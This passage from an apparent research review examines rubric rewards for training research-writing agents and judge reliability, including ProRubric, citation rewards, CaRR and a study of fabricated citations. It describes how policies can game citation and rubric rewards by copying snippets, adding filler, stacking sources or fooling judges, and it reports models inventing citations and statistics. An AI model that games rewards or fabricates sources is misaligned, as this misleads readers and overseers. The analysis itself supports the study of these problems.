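Grouping can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, so each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that makes an answer fail the group whatever else it contains. A language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending in its failure clause, and the judge gives one verdict on whether the answer meets the paragraph. Because ProRubric changes the wording of the criteria as well as the scoring arithmetic, the researchers also tested groups that kept the original criteria word for word to separate the two effects.

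| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

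Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. All the alternatives also achieved higher coverage than the additive reward, so adding up points wasn't the best way to train even for HealthBench's coverage score, which is additive.

Giving partial credit for a group worked about as well as the conjunctive rule. So did having the judge read the whole checklist and give one mark, the method that had already performed best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. None of these rewards scores each criterion separately and then adds up the points. Using a single group gave a weaker training signal, because in about two-thirds of cases all eight answers to a question received the same reward.

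Every trained version still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The larger model scored 62.5 before training and 45.8 after training with ProRubric. Judges that didn't use a rubric gave conflicting results on the smaller model's medical answers. With ties excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric-trained model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

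One reason is that the groups' points are still added together. In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns 32 criteria worth 233 points into four groups. Recognizing the emergency is worth 59 points, possible causes 118, expected tests 36 and clear communication 20. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends calculating how much of the score remains when an answer fails an essential requirement but meets all the others. An answer that fails to recognize the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%.

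Scoring the edited answers under the new rewards shows the same weakness. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test lowered it by 5.8. But deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2 points, probably because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group, so the deletion couldn't lower their score for that group any further.

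### Regrouping the data-centre example

The ranking of the two reports reverses if the range, drivers and explanation form one group (6 points) and the table and sources form another (4 points). Report A completes only the second group and scores 0.4, while Report B completes only the first and scores 0.6. But this result depends on the grouping, and someone could just as reasonably put the range with the table and sources, since all three concern data, and leave the drivers with the explanation.

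| Grouping | A | B | A, if an empty explanation fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (additive) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Range, drivers, explanation / table, sources | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Drivers, explanation / range, table, sources | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All five together | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A wins by a wider margin under the second grouping than under the additive reward. If all five criteria are in one group, the reports tie at zero and GRPO can't learn from the difference between them.

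Grouping can also increase the reward for fooling the judge, as the last column shows. If the judge accepts "Forecasts differ widely" as an explanation, A gets full marks under every rule. That sentence is worth 0.3 under the additive reward but 0.6 under the first grouping, because the points for the range and the drivers also depend on the explanation.

### Where the additive reward did less harm

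The collapse occurred mostly in the medical domain. In writing and dialogue, judges working without the rubric preferred the policy trained with additive rewards to the untrained one. To compare the domains, the researchers scored answers to 200 prompts in each on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. They also repeated the edits to the untrained model's answers in every domain.

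| Domain | Change in appropriateness, additive | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric | Additive points for naming an item | Additive points for unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The medical reward gives the most credit for both kinds of addition, and medical answers worsened the most, which fits the theory. The writing reward gives nearly as much credit for unrequested substance, yet training made the writing answers more appropriate. Rewarding additions is evidently not enough to make answers worse, and the researchers don't explain why writing is an exception.

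Science is the closest of these domains to research reports, and there DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the additively trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs. But the same judge passed almost none of the preferred answers when it checked them for repetition and unhelpful material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. Completeness evidently outweighed these faults in its comparisons. The additive reward also led to slightly higher coverage than ProRubric on ResearchQA (62.9 against 61.1), partly because ProRubric's answers sometimes left out niche cases. Compensation may do little harm in a literature review, where readers want breadth, but a report that has to support a decision is more like the medical case.

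The domains also differ in their rubrics. Science questions had about 7.5 criteria each, some with negative weights, while questions in the other domains had 27 to 32 criteria with positive weights. The study therefore doesn't show whether the subject or the type of rubric made the difference.

### When all-or-nothing rules work

He et al. found that a strict rule worked better for instruction following. Rewarding an answer only when it met every criterion gave an overall score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for a reward equal to the share of criteria met. Mixing the two gave 55.7. The strict rule suits this task because a user who gives several instructions usually wants all of them followed.

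By contrast, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found that hard gating, which removes a criterion's points whenever something it depends on fails, did worse than the ordinary sum. They mapped which criteria depend on others. Credit for using evidence, for example, should depend on the facts being right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under each of three scoring rules and averaged its scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The model scored 66.4 with the ordinary sum, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with their own method, GEAR, which reduces the points instead of removing them. GEAR keeps 60% of a criterion's credit when a weak prerequisite clearly fails and 20% when a strong one does. In the data-centre example, if the explanation were a strong prerequisite for the table, A's table would earn 0.4 points instead of 2.

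The judge's mistakes probably explain much of the difference between hard and soft rules. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect answer passes a group of five criteria about 77% of the time and a group of thirty about 21% of the time. Lv, Chen and colleagues used a small training judge, Qwen3-8B. They also suggest that hard gating discards valid partial credit. But their gates follow a map of dependencies rather than ProRubric's groups, so their result is only indirect evidence against ProRubric's rule.

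*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which uses tasks involving images, divides criteria into essential and additional ones and applies a strict rule only to the essential ones. The whole reward drops to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. This completely prevents points for other criteria from making up for an essential failure, which ProRubric doesn't do. But the method also changes how the criteria are checked, so its better results can't be credited to this rule alone.

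### Missing criteria or the wrong arithmetic?

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed the medical reversal on incomplete rubrics, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* states that the medical criteria are not to blame. The two explanations are compatible, because points for a table can make up for a missing explanation even when the rubric is complete, and no way of combining points can penalize a fault that the rubric never mentions.

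Mahmoud and colleagues show that the reversal occurs and that presence criteria dominate, but they did not test whether one caused the other. They suggest reweighting the criteria and adding negative ones as next steps.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this more directly. Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, so how points are combined matters, but about two-thirds of the loss remained unexplained. In science, no single change recovered more than 3.2 points, whether it was grouping the original criteria, giving one overall mark or rewording each criterion separately. ProRubric, which combines grouping and rewriting, recovered 7.5.

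The paper's own results also support Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the additive reward otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. Combining ProRubric with the new criterion raised it to 43.1. This is good evidence that the rubrics were missing something important, although the new criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria used to measure the result.

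Ryu and colleagues had gained very little from adding general criteria against padding and errors. The weight may explain part of the difference, since the new appropriateness criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the rubric's total. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and when DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of those failures, it judged about half unjustified.

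Lv, Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of repair more evenly. Writing the dependencies into the criteria while keeping the ordinary sum raised the average score over two models from 66.5 to 70.2. Applying the same dependencies through GEAR, with the original wording, raised it to 73.3. Rewording the criteria therefore produced a little over half the gain that GEAR did. People also preferred answers from models trained with GEAR to answers from models trained with the ordinary sum in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties, though they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether experts would find them correct.

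## Citations that are present but do not support the claim

In the data-centre example, Report A earns two points for citing five or more sources. A judge can award those points by counting, but a reader needs each source to exist, have a working link, support the claim, and be reliable. A criterion such as "cites sources" does not distinguish between these four properties, although a citation can have some and lack others.

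| Property | What it takes to check | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A search of an index or archive | An agency report that nobody wrote |
| The link works | A request to the address | A real report that has moved |
| The source supports the claim | The text of the source | A forecast for 2026, cited for 2030 |
| The source is reliable | Knowledge of who produced it and how | A press release from a firm that sells cooling equipment |

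A judge that sees only the report can't properly check any of the four properties. It can count the citations and see whether they look complete. It may recognize a famous source from its training, and a respected name, such as a national statistics office, suggests reliability, but an invented citation can carry such a name too. To check the first three properties, the judge needs a search tool or a stored copy of what the agent read.

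### How a citation reward works

DR Tulu's training software stores each snippet that a search returns under an ID, which the agent cites. A program can then check that the ID exists, and the judge can read the cited snippet. Shao and colleagues used this to build a citation reward, which they added to the rubric reward.

The software first splits the report into claims, some with citations and some without. The judge gives each claim two marks:

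- **Recall** measures support. A cited claim gets 1 if its snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation gets 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't.
- **Precision** measures relevance. A cited claim gets 1 if its snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets 1, since it has no irrelevant source.

The two marks combine into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. With $r$ for recall and $p$ for precision, a claim's score and the reward for the whole report are

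$$F_1 = \frac{2rp}{r+p}, \qquad R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,V$$

where $\overline{F_1}$ is the average over all the claims, $V$ is the share of cited IDs that exist, and a claim with two zeros scores 0. A short report with five claims might get these marks:

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast that its snippet states | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A forecast and its cause, where the snippet gives only the forecast | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
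| A claim that cites an unrelated snippet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A statistic with no citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A linking sentence that needs no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.53. If every ID exists, the reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4, or 0.72.

Zhu and colleagues adapted this reward for DeepRubric, where it makes up a fifth of the total. They kept the F1 part and made the other part also depend on how many different sources the report cites, up to six, and how evenly it spreads them through the text. Neither version measures how reliable a source is, so an anonymous forum post earns as much as an official survey if it contains the claim.

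### Ways to raise the citation score

Copying retrieved text word for word, which Shao and colleagues give as an example of gaming, can raise both marks. A copied sentence is certain to be relevant to the snippet it came from, and it should also get full marks for recall. DeepRubric's instructions to the judge further encourage copying by describing a fully supported claim as one where the statement and the snippet are "almost identical", so a careful paraphrase could score lower than a copy. A report made of copied sentences could have perfect citations without explaining why forecasts differ, unless one of its sources did. Shao and colleagues don't report how often DR Tulu copied text this way.

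The formulas could be gamed in at least two other ways, though neither paper reports a policy doing so. One is to add filler. A linking sentence that needs no citation scores 1, so adding five of them to the report above would raise its average F1 from 0.53 to 0.77 and its citation reward from 0.72 to 0.86 without removing any of the unsupported claims.

The other is to attach extra sources to a claim that already has a good one. The judge reads all the snippets for a claim together, so adding an irrelevant snippet to a relevant one may not lower the score. In DeepRubric, extra sources also increase the reward. Going from one source to six adds about 0.013, out of a maximum total of 1, if nothing else changes. A report with 20 claims would gain slightly less by correcting two unsupported ones. The increase is small, but GRPO can magnify it when the reports in a group otherwise have similar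 scores.

The citation reward may not matter much to the final result. Shao and colleagues split one training run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, and the branches performed about equally well. They conclude that the rubrics drive DR Tulu's gains. This makes it less likely that its large improvement on ScholarQA-CS2 came from rewarding citations directly.

But the two branches share their earlier training, so the policy may have learned good citation habits before they split. The main run used the citation reward for only the first 650 steps. Zhu and colleagues report that DR Tulu's citation recall on ScholarQA-CS2 was 51.6 after fine-tuning, 76.1 after 1,000 steps and 73.7 after 1,900. The policy mostly kept its citation habits without the reward, which fits either explanation.

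### Rewarding a connected chain of evidence

A report can support each of its claims and still fail to support its conclusion. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) address this in *Chaining the Evidence* with Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), which give credit only for cited facts that connect to the agent's answer. They trained on questions that take several steps to solve but have one short answer. An invented example is "Which architect designed the headquarters of the utility that supplies a data centre opened in 2019 on the site of a former paper mill?"

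Before training, a language model breaks each question into statements of a single fact:

1. The data centre opened in 2019.
2. The data centre stands on the site of a former paper mill.
3. The utility supplies the data centre.
4. The architect designed the utility's headquarters.

These statements are the rubric. The judge first checks whether the answer names the data centre, the utility and the architect. It then checks each statement, with the names filled in, against the pages the answer cites. Finally, a program starts from the architect and follows the supported statements from one name to the next. Only the statements it reaches earn credit.

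If the agent finds support for every statement except the third, a plain count would give it three out of four. CaRR gives it one out of four, because nothing links the utility to the data centre. The agent may have found a data centre that fits the description but has no connection to its answer.

The CaRR score adds to the reward only when the final answer is correct:

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{answer}}\,\hat{R}_{\text{CaRR}}$$

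$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{R}_{\text{CaRR}}$ is the CaRR score divided by the highest CaRR score in the group. The judge accepts support from any cited page, so an agent could try to earn credit by citing every page it opened. To prevent this, the software reads at most 20 cited addresses.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. This table gives the smaller model's average accuracy on four sets of difficult search questions, including BrowseComp.

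| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 30.3 |
| Reward for the correct answer only | 28.7 |
| Correct answer plus CaRR | 36.6 |
| CaRR without the connection check | 31.9 |
| CaRR for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

The connection check accounts for more than half of the gain over the answer-only reward. Without it, agents learned to find names that satisfied isolated statements but were unrelated to the answer. For the larger model, CaRR outperformed the answer-only reward by 6.0 points.

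The answer-only reward also made the evidence worse. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all the larger models answered correctly, with about ten statements each, the fine-tuned model supported and connected 4.5 statements on average. The average was 4.0 after answer-only training and 5.2 after CaRR training. Even the best model left about half of the chain without evidence on questions it answered correctly. These counts use CaRR's own measure, which favors the model trained on it. People agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts on support, but they checked only ten answers, all from a model that had not yet been trained against this judge.

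CaRR is hard to apply to a report, because a broad question has no single answer for the chain to lead to. The last row of the table suggests that this matters, since CaRR did harm when it also rewarded wrong answers. The larger model still wrote better reports after CaRR training, scoring 42.0 on DeepResearchBench against 39.3 with the answer-only reward, but those scores don't show whether the citations improved.

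### Broken links in commercial systems

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether links work. For each dead link, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A saved copy means the page once existed. The first five systems in this table answered questions from DeepResearchBench, and the last three answered questions from ExpertQA, which covers 32 professional and academic fields.

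| System | Released | Dead links | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | April 2025 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | March 2025 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | February 2025 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | March 2025 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9.4% | not given |
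| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 8.5% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 4.2% | not given |

Rao and colleagues call the links in the last column hallucinated and treat the rates as lower bounds. The rates could also be too high, because a link to a real page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated.

The paper reports that deep research agents invent links more often than models that do a single search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. The higher rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than most of the single-search models.

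Citing more did not make the citations better. Google's agent gave 113 links per question and had the highest failure rate. On ExpertQA, GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 11, but GPT-5.1's links were dead twice as often. The rate of dead links also varied by subject, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

The study doesn't measure how reliable the sources are, but it does report that Reddit supplied 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links and less than 1% of the other two models'. A forum can be a good source for what users think of a product, but it is usually a poor one for a forecast of electricity use.

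Dead links are relatively easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the three ExpertQA models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or put pages behind a paywall. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano (August 2025), called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. A model can also replace a dead link with any working page, even one that doesn't support the claim.

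### Where unsupported claims come from

Citations that don't support their claims are a bigger problem than broken links. ScholarQA-CS2 measures citation recall, roughly how far a report's citations support its claims. Zhu and colleagues list scores of 43.1 for OpenAI's deep research agent, 37.6 for Perplexity's (February 2025), 45.6 for GPT-5 with search (August 2025) and 29.4 for Gemini 3 Pro with search (November 2025). DeepRubric's model scored 72.2. The comparison favors the small open agents because their training rewarded much the same thing and because they cite exact snippets, while commercial systems usually link to whole pages.

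In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported claims to the part of the system that introduced them. They tested the three systems that led DeepResearchBench's open-source ranking in May 2026. In each system, searcher agents retrieve and condense pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. One of the three, MS-Agent, also has a reporter agent that drafts the chapters.

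For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge checks whether the cited sources support it. If they don't, the method works back through the system from the orchestrator, comparing the sentence with what each agent had received, and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. The paper calls the mistake a hallucination if the agent added something its inputs don't support. Otherwise, the agent made a citation mistake by relying on uncited material, leaving the citation out or citing only some of the sources it needed.

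| System | Claims that the citations support | Where the errors arose | Share that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were faulty citations rather than invented facts. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID of an internal note, which no reader could open. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached a precise but invented statistic to a real source. A judge that only counts sources would give that citation full credit, and so would a program that checks that the link works.

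TrajectoryKit's reports nevertheless scored about as well as MS-Agent's on DeepResearchBench's measure of report quality. This is strong evidence that a good score for a report's content is a poor guide to the quality of its citations.

The method probably assigns too much blame to the orchestrator. It stops at the first mistake it finds as it works backward, so if the researcher and the orchestrator both made mistakes, only the orchestrator's counts. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. The test covered only 20 questions and left out tables. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the method's verdicts matched human verdicts 76% of the time.

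Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from about 64.5% to 70%, and report quality hardly changed. The standard errors are three to four points, so the gain in recall could be partly chance. The first repair also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is a more convincing gain.

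### Does training cause fabricated citations?

None of these measurements shows that a reward caused the errors, because an agent could also misreport a source through carelessness or lack of ability. Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate inability from incentive in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and registered the hypotheses and methods before querying any model, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

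The study used 900 questions across US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions called for a well-known source, 100 for a real but obscure one, and 100 for something that doesn't exist, so that any citation would be false. The 12 models came from three families, built on Llama 3.1 (July 2024) at two sizes and OLMo 2 (November 2024). Each family had a base model, trained only to predict text, and three versions from successive stages of later training, or *post-training*, which were imitation of worked examples, learning from preferences, and the final release. The models had no search tool, so they had to cite from memory.

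Each model answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. One prompt was neutral, one asked for at least two academic citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. Naboulsi checked the citations against bibliographic and legal databases, then used a language model with web search to check those the databases did not confirm. An answer counted as containing a fabrication if at least one of its citations was false.

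| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Asks for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations more than doubled fabrication in the post-trained models and nearly eliminated it in the base models. The pattern held in all three fields.

The base models mostly stopped citing when the prompt asked for sources, so the drop didn't come from being more careful. It also didn't hold for every base model. Naboulsi later added three models, and one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024), went from 47.8% to 71.7%. The rise in post-trained models was nearly the same in the larger set, where it went from 35.2% to 74.9%.

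The 12-model study included a prompt for long answers because they have more room for false citations. Under that prompt, post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of answers, about 28 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the higher rate under the citation prompt.

The size of this gap depends on a correction. The original plan was to accept every citation that the databases confirmed, but only 12 of 20 such citations passed a manual check. Naboulsi had the language model re-examine 6,852 database-confirmed citations and reports the results with and without this correction. Without it, the gap is 12.6 points.

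#### A grader that counts citations

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to stand in for a careless grader. Its only inputs were surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. Naboulsi trained it on answers from Llama-based models, then used it to compare answers from the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2. It preferred the post-trained model's answer 85.8% of the time.

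When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, close to chance, so the grader was rewarding the number of citations rather than convincing details. A rubric item that requires five or more sources creates the same incentive. This result shows that such a grader would favor models that fabricate more, but it doesn't show that those models were trained with a similar grader.

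#### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi's main prediction was that if post-training had taught models to fabricate when it is advantageous, fabrication would rise most on questions about obscure sources. A model is unlikely to remember these sources, but a made-up citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check.

The rate on these questions rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15, it had an 83% chance, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. This is reasonable but not decisive evidence against the prediction.

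Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, when models imitate examples and receive no reward. Learning from preferences added less, and the last stage added almost nothing. This fits poorly with the idea that rewards taught these models to fabricate, unless the examples they imitated came from models that had already learned to do so.

#### Why the answer is "possibly, but not proven"

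Naboulsi concludes that fake citations fit some predictions of reward hacking, but that ordinary instruction-following could explain the same results. Post-trained models tend to follow instructions, so a model that is told to give two citations and can't recall any may invent them, even if it was never rewarded for doing so. The study can't separate the two explanations because it compared models already trained by others and never varied a reward.

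The exact percentages are also uncertain. Naboulsi alone checked a sample by hand. In that sample, about 78% of the citations that the method labeled fabricated were fabricated, and the method caught about 78% of all the fabricated ones. The language model that examined the citations also became stricter partway through the study, for unknown reasons. Tests showed no clear sign that this affected the comparison between training stages, but they were less conclusive about the comparison between prompts.

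In another experiment, a simple classifier that read the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter post-trained model could usually distinguish fabricated citations from real ones. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The model's activity therefore carries information about whether a citation is fabricated, but this doesn't show that the model knows it is making something up.

The results apply only indirectly to research-writing agents, which can search for a source instead of inventing one. The study also measured only whether sources exist. It had a category for real sources that don't support the claim, the fault Hirsch and colleagues found so often, but the checking process never used it. Shao and colleagues did vary a citation reward, but it rewarded support rather than quantity, and they compared overall performance rather than false citations. A direct test would train two copies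 of the same agent, one rewarded for the number of sources and the other for sources that support its claims, and then check the citations in both sets of reports.

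## Tables, figures and quantified ranges

The data-centre rubric gives two points for a comparison table and two for a quantified range. Like a long list of sources, both make a report look thorough, and a model can produce a table or a range without doing the work that would make it useful.

A comparison table helps a reader when it compares things on the same terms and the reader can trace each value to its source, but this invented table meets neither condition.

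| Forecaster | Forecast | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| An energy agency | 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) worldwide in 2030 | Strong growth |
| A consultancy | 12% of US electricity in 2030 | Rapid growth |
| An equipment maker | 120 gigawatts of capacity in Europe by 2028 | Very strong growth |

The table would earn the two points despite its flaws. Even if every figure is accurate, no two are comparable, because they differ in region and unit, and one is for a different year. None has a source. The last column repeats what the text would already say, and its labels barely distinguish the forecasts.

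Developers reward quantitative content. The evaluation guidelines in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes a research-writing agent, put hard data comparison ahead of polished prose when the question asks for a comparison. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) grades data-analysis reports on a five-point scale, where a 3 requires at least one concrete numerical finding and a 4 requires several, plus simple statistics. Neither guide rewards numbers alone, since the first also covers whether key data points are correct and the second requires clear caveats for its top mark.

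Other rubrics come closer to what a reader needs. One criterion in *Dr. Bench* (2025) is whether a report gives the source and date of the data it cites. *DEER* (2025) has 66 items on whether a report covers what it should and 35 on how well it does so. With items split this way, a grader could credit the invented table for coverage but still fail it on quality.

A table that repeats the text is hard to catch. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, say that judges often miss repetition when they read a whole report. Their judge therefore compares two paragraphs at a time, scores each pair from 0 (repetitive) to 4 (independent), and averages the scores. The method covers tables but not charts, and a single redundant table would hardly change the average. A report with 30 blocks of text has 435 possible pairs, so if the table duplicates one paragraph and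 nothing else overlaps, the average is 3.99. To save money, the team also checked at most about 30 pairs per report, which would leave a 7% chance of checking the redundant pair.

### How judges compare research reports

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell better research reports from worse ones. Its 331 comparisons consist of 160 pairs of reports, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in each comparison answer the same question and differ in length by no more than 10%, not counting links, so a judge can't do well just by picking the longest.

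The correct order comes mainly from rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports using the rubrics that came with the questions, and annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them then checked the order. The annotators initially agreed with one another 63% of the time, rising to about 85% after discussion. The 19 models tested had to judge without those rubrics. This table shows how often six of them were right.

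| Model | Better of two | Best of three | Exact order of three | Best of four | Exact order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0% | 62.3% | 42.8% | 54.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 66.3% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 72.7% | 48.5% |
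| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 68.1% | 66.7% | 47.8% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| *Random guessing* | *50%* | *33%* | *17%* | *25%* | *4%* |

The first four are general-purpose language models that read the reports together and compare them. The last two are learned reward models that score each report. The language models were clearly better on pairs, but on larger sets the reward models sometimes beat GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4.1's score on pairs may be too high, because Liu and colleagues used it in an early stage of scoring some of the reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash may also benefit from its similarity to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

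When language models scored each report separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by about 25 points on average. Qwen3-235B Instruct fell to 52.5%, close to chance. The models tended to give every report an 80 or an 85. This is a good argument for using a rubric in training, where the judge usually has to score each report by itself.

#### What the judges got wrong

Liu and colleagues then examined 52 wrong judgments by three of the language models, all from 20 difficult comparisons.

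| Error | Share | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong features | 63.5% | Judged by qualities that the rubric doesn't measure |
| Gaps in knowledge | 7.7% | Treated a true fact as false |
| Blindness to sourcing | 7.7% | Overlooked missing or invented references |
| Structural or length bias | 7.7% | Took length, headings or layout for depth |
| Other | 13.5% | Gave no reasoning |

Each 7.7% represents only four judgments. The largest category is also weaker evidence against the judges than it appears, because they had never seen the rubric they were supposed to match. In the data-centre example, the rubric gives Report A the higher score, so a judge that preferred Report B for its explanation would be counted as wrong. If the annotators hadn't removed the comparison, this error would be classified as "wrong features".

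Liu and colleagues observe that dense tables or numbers often lead judges to overlook whether the data is correct or traceable. In one comparison of two reports on neural networks that keep learning, the better report had 40 references. The other had none, but it mentioned a "60.82% power reduction" and a paper in *Nature Communications*. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the report without references for being specific, even while acknowledging that its citations might not be real.

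Numbers also influenced judgments in other categories. Asked whether small models learn more from reinforcement learning or from imitating larger models, all three judges chose a report with recent sources and a concrete gain on a mathematics test. The rubric gave most weight to why imitation works better, which only the other report explained. Liu and colleagues classified this case as "wrong features", so their 7.7% for structural and length bias doesn't measure how often tables and numbers mislead a judge.

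Judges that do question a number can also be wrong. Two reports on Chinese cinema gave the same box-office record of 154.46 *yi* yuan, about $2.1 billion. A *yi* is 100 million, but Qwen3-235B read it as a billion and called the figure a fabrication. It objected to the figure in only one of the two reports.

### Isolating the effect of formatting and numbers

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human experts on two collections of research reports. The judges agreed with the experts' preferences 64.6% of the time on 200 plain-text reports and 44.6% of the time on 640 documents that kept their tables, figures and layout. Giving the judges a rubric raised agreement from 54.8% to 70.8% on the plain-text reports, but only from 41.8% to 47.9% on the formatted ones.

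The collections also differ in their questions and languages, so the tables may not explain the difference in results. A judge also counts as wrong if it gives two reports the same score when the experts preferred one, so the 44.6% doesn't mean that judges do worse than chance. In one case, a chemist asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on software syntax and general background, with a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

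*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of formatting by changing it while leaving the content alone. The team used pairs of chat answers for which people had already chosen the better one. A language model added attractive formatting to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. The team did the same with specific details such as numbers and technical terms. A second model checked that the better answer was still better. This table shows how often a judge that had originally chosen correctly switched to the worse answer.

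| Judge | Formatting | Numbers and technical detail |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.2% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.4% | 12.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Auto-J-13B (trained as a judge) | 61.9% | 75.1% |

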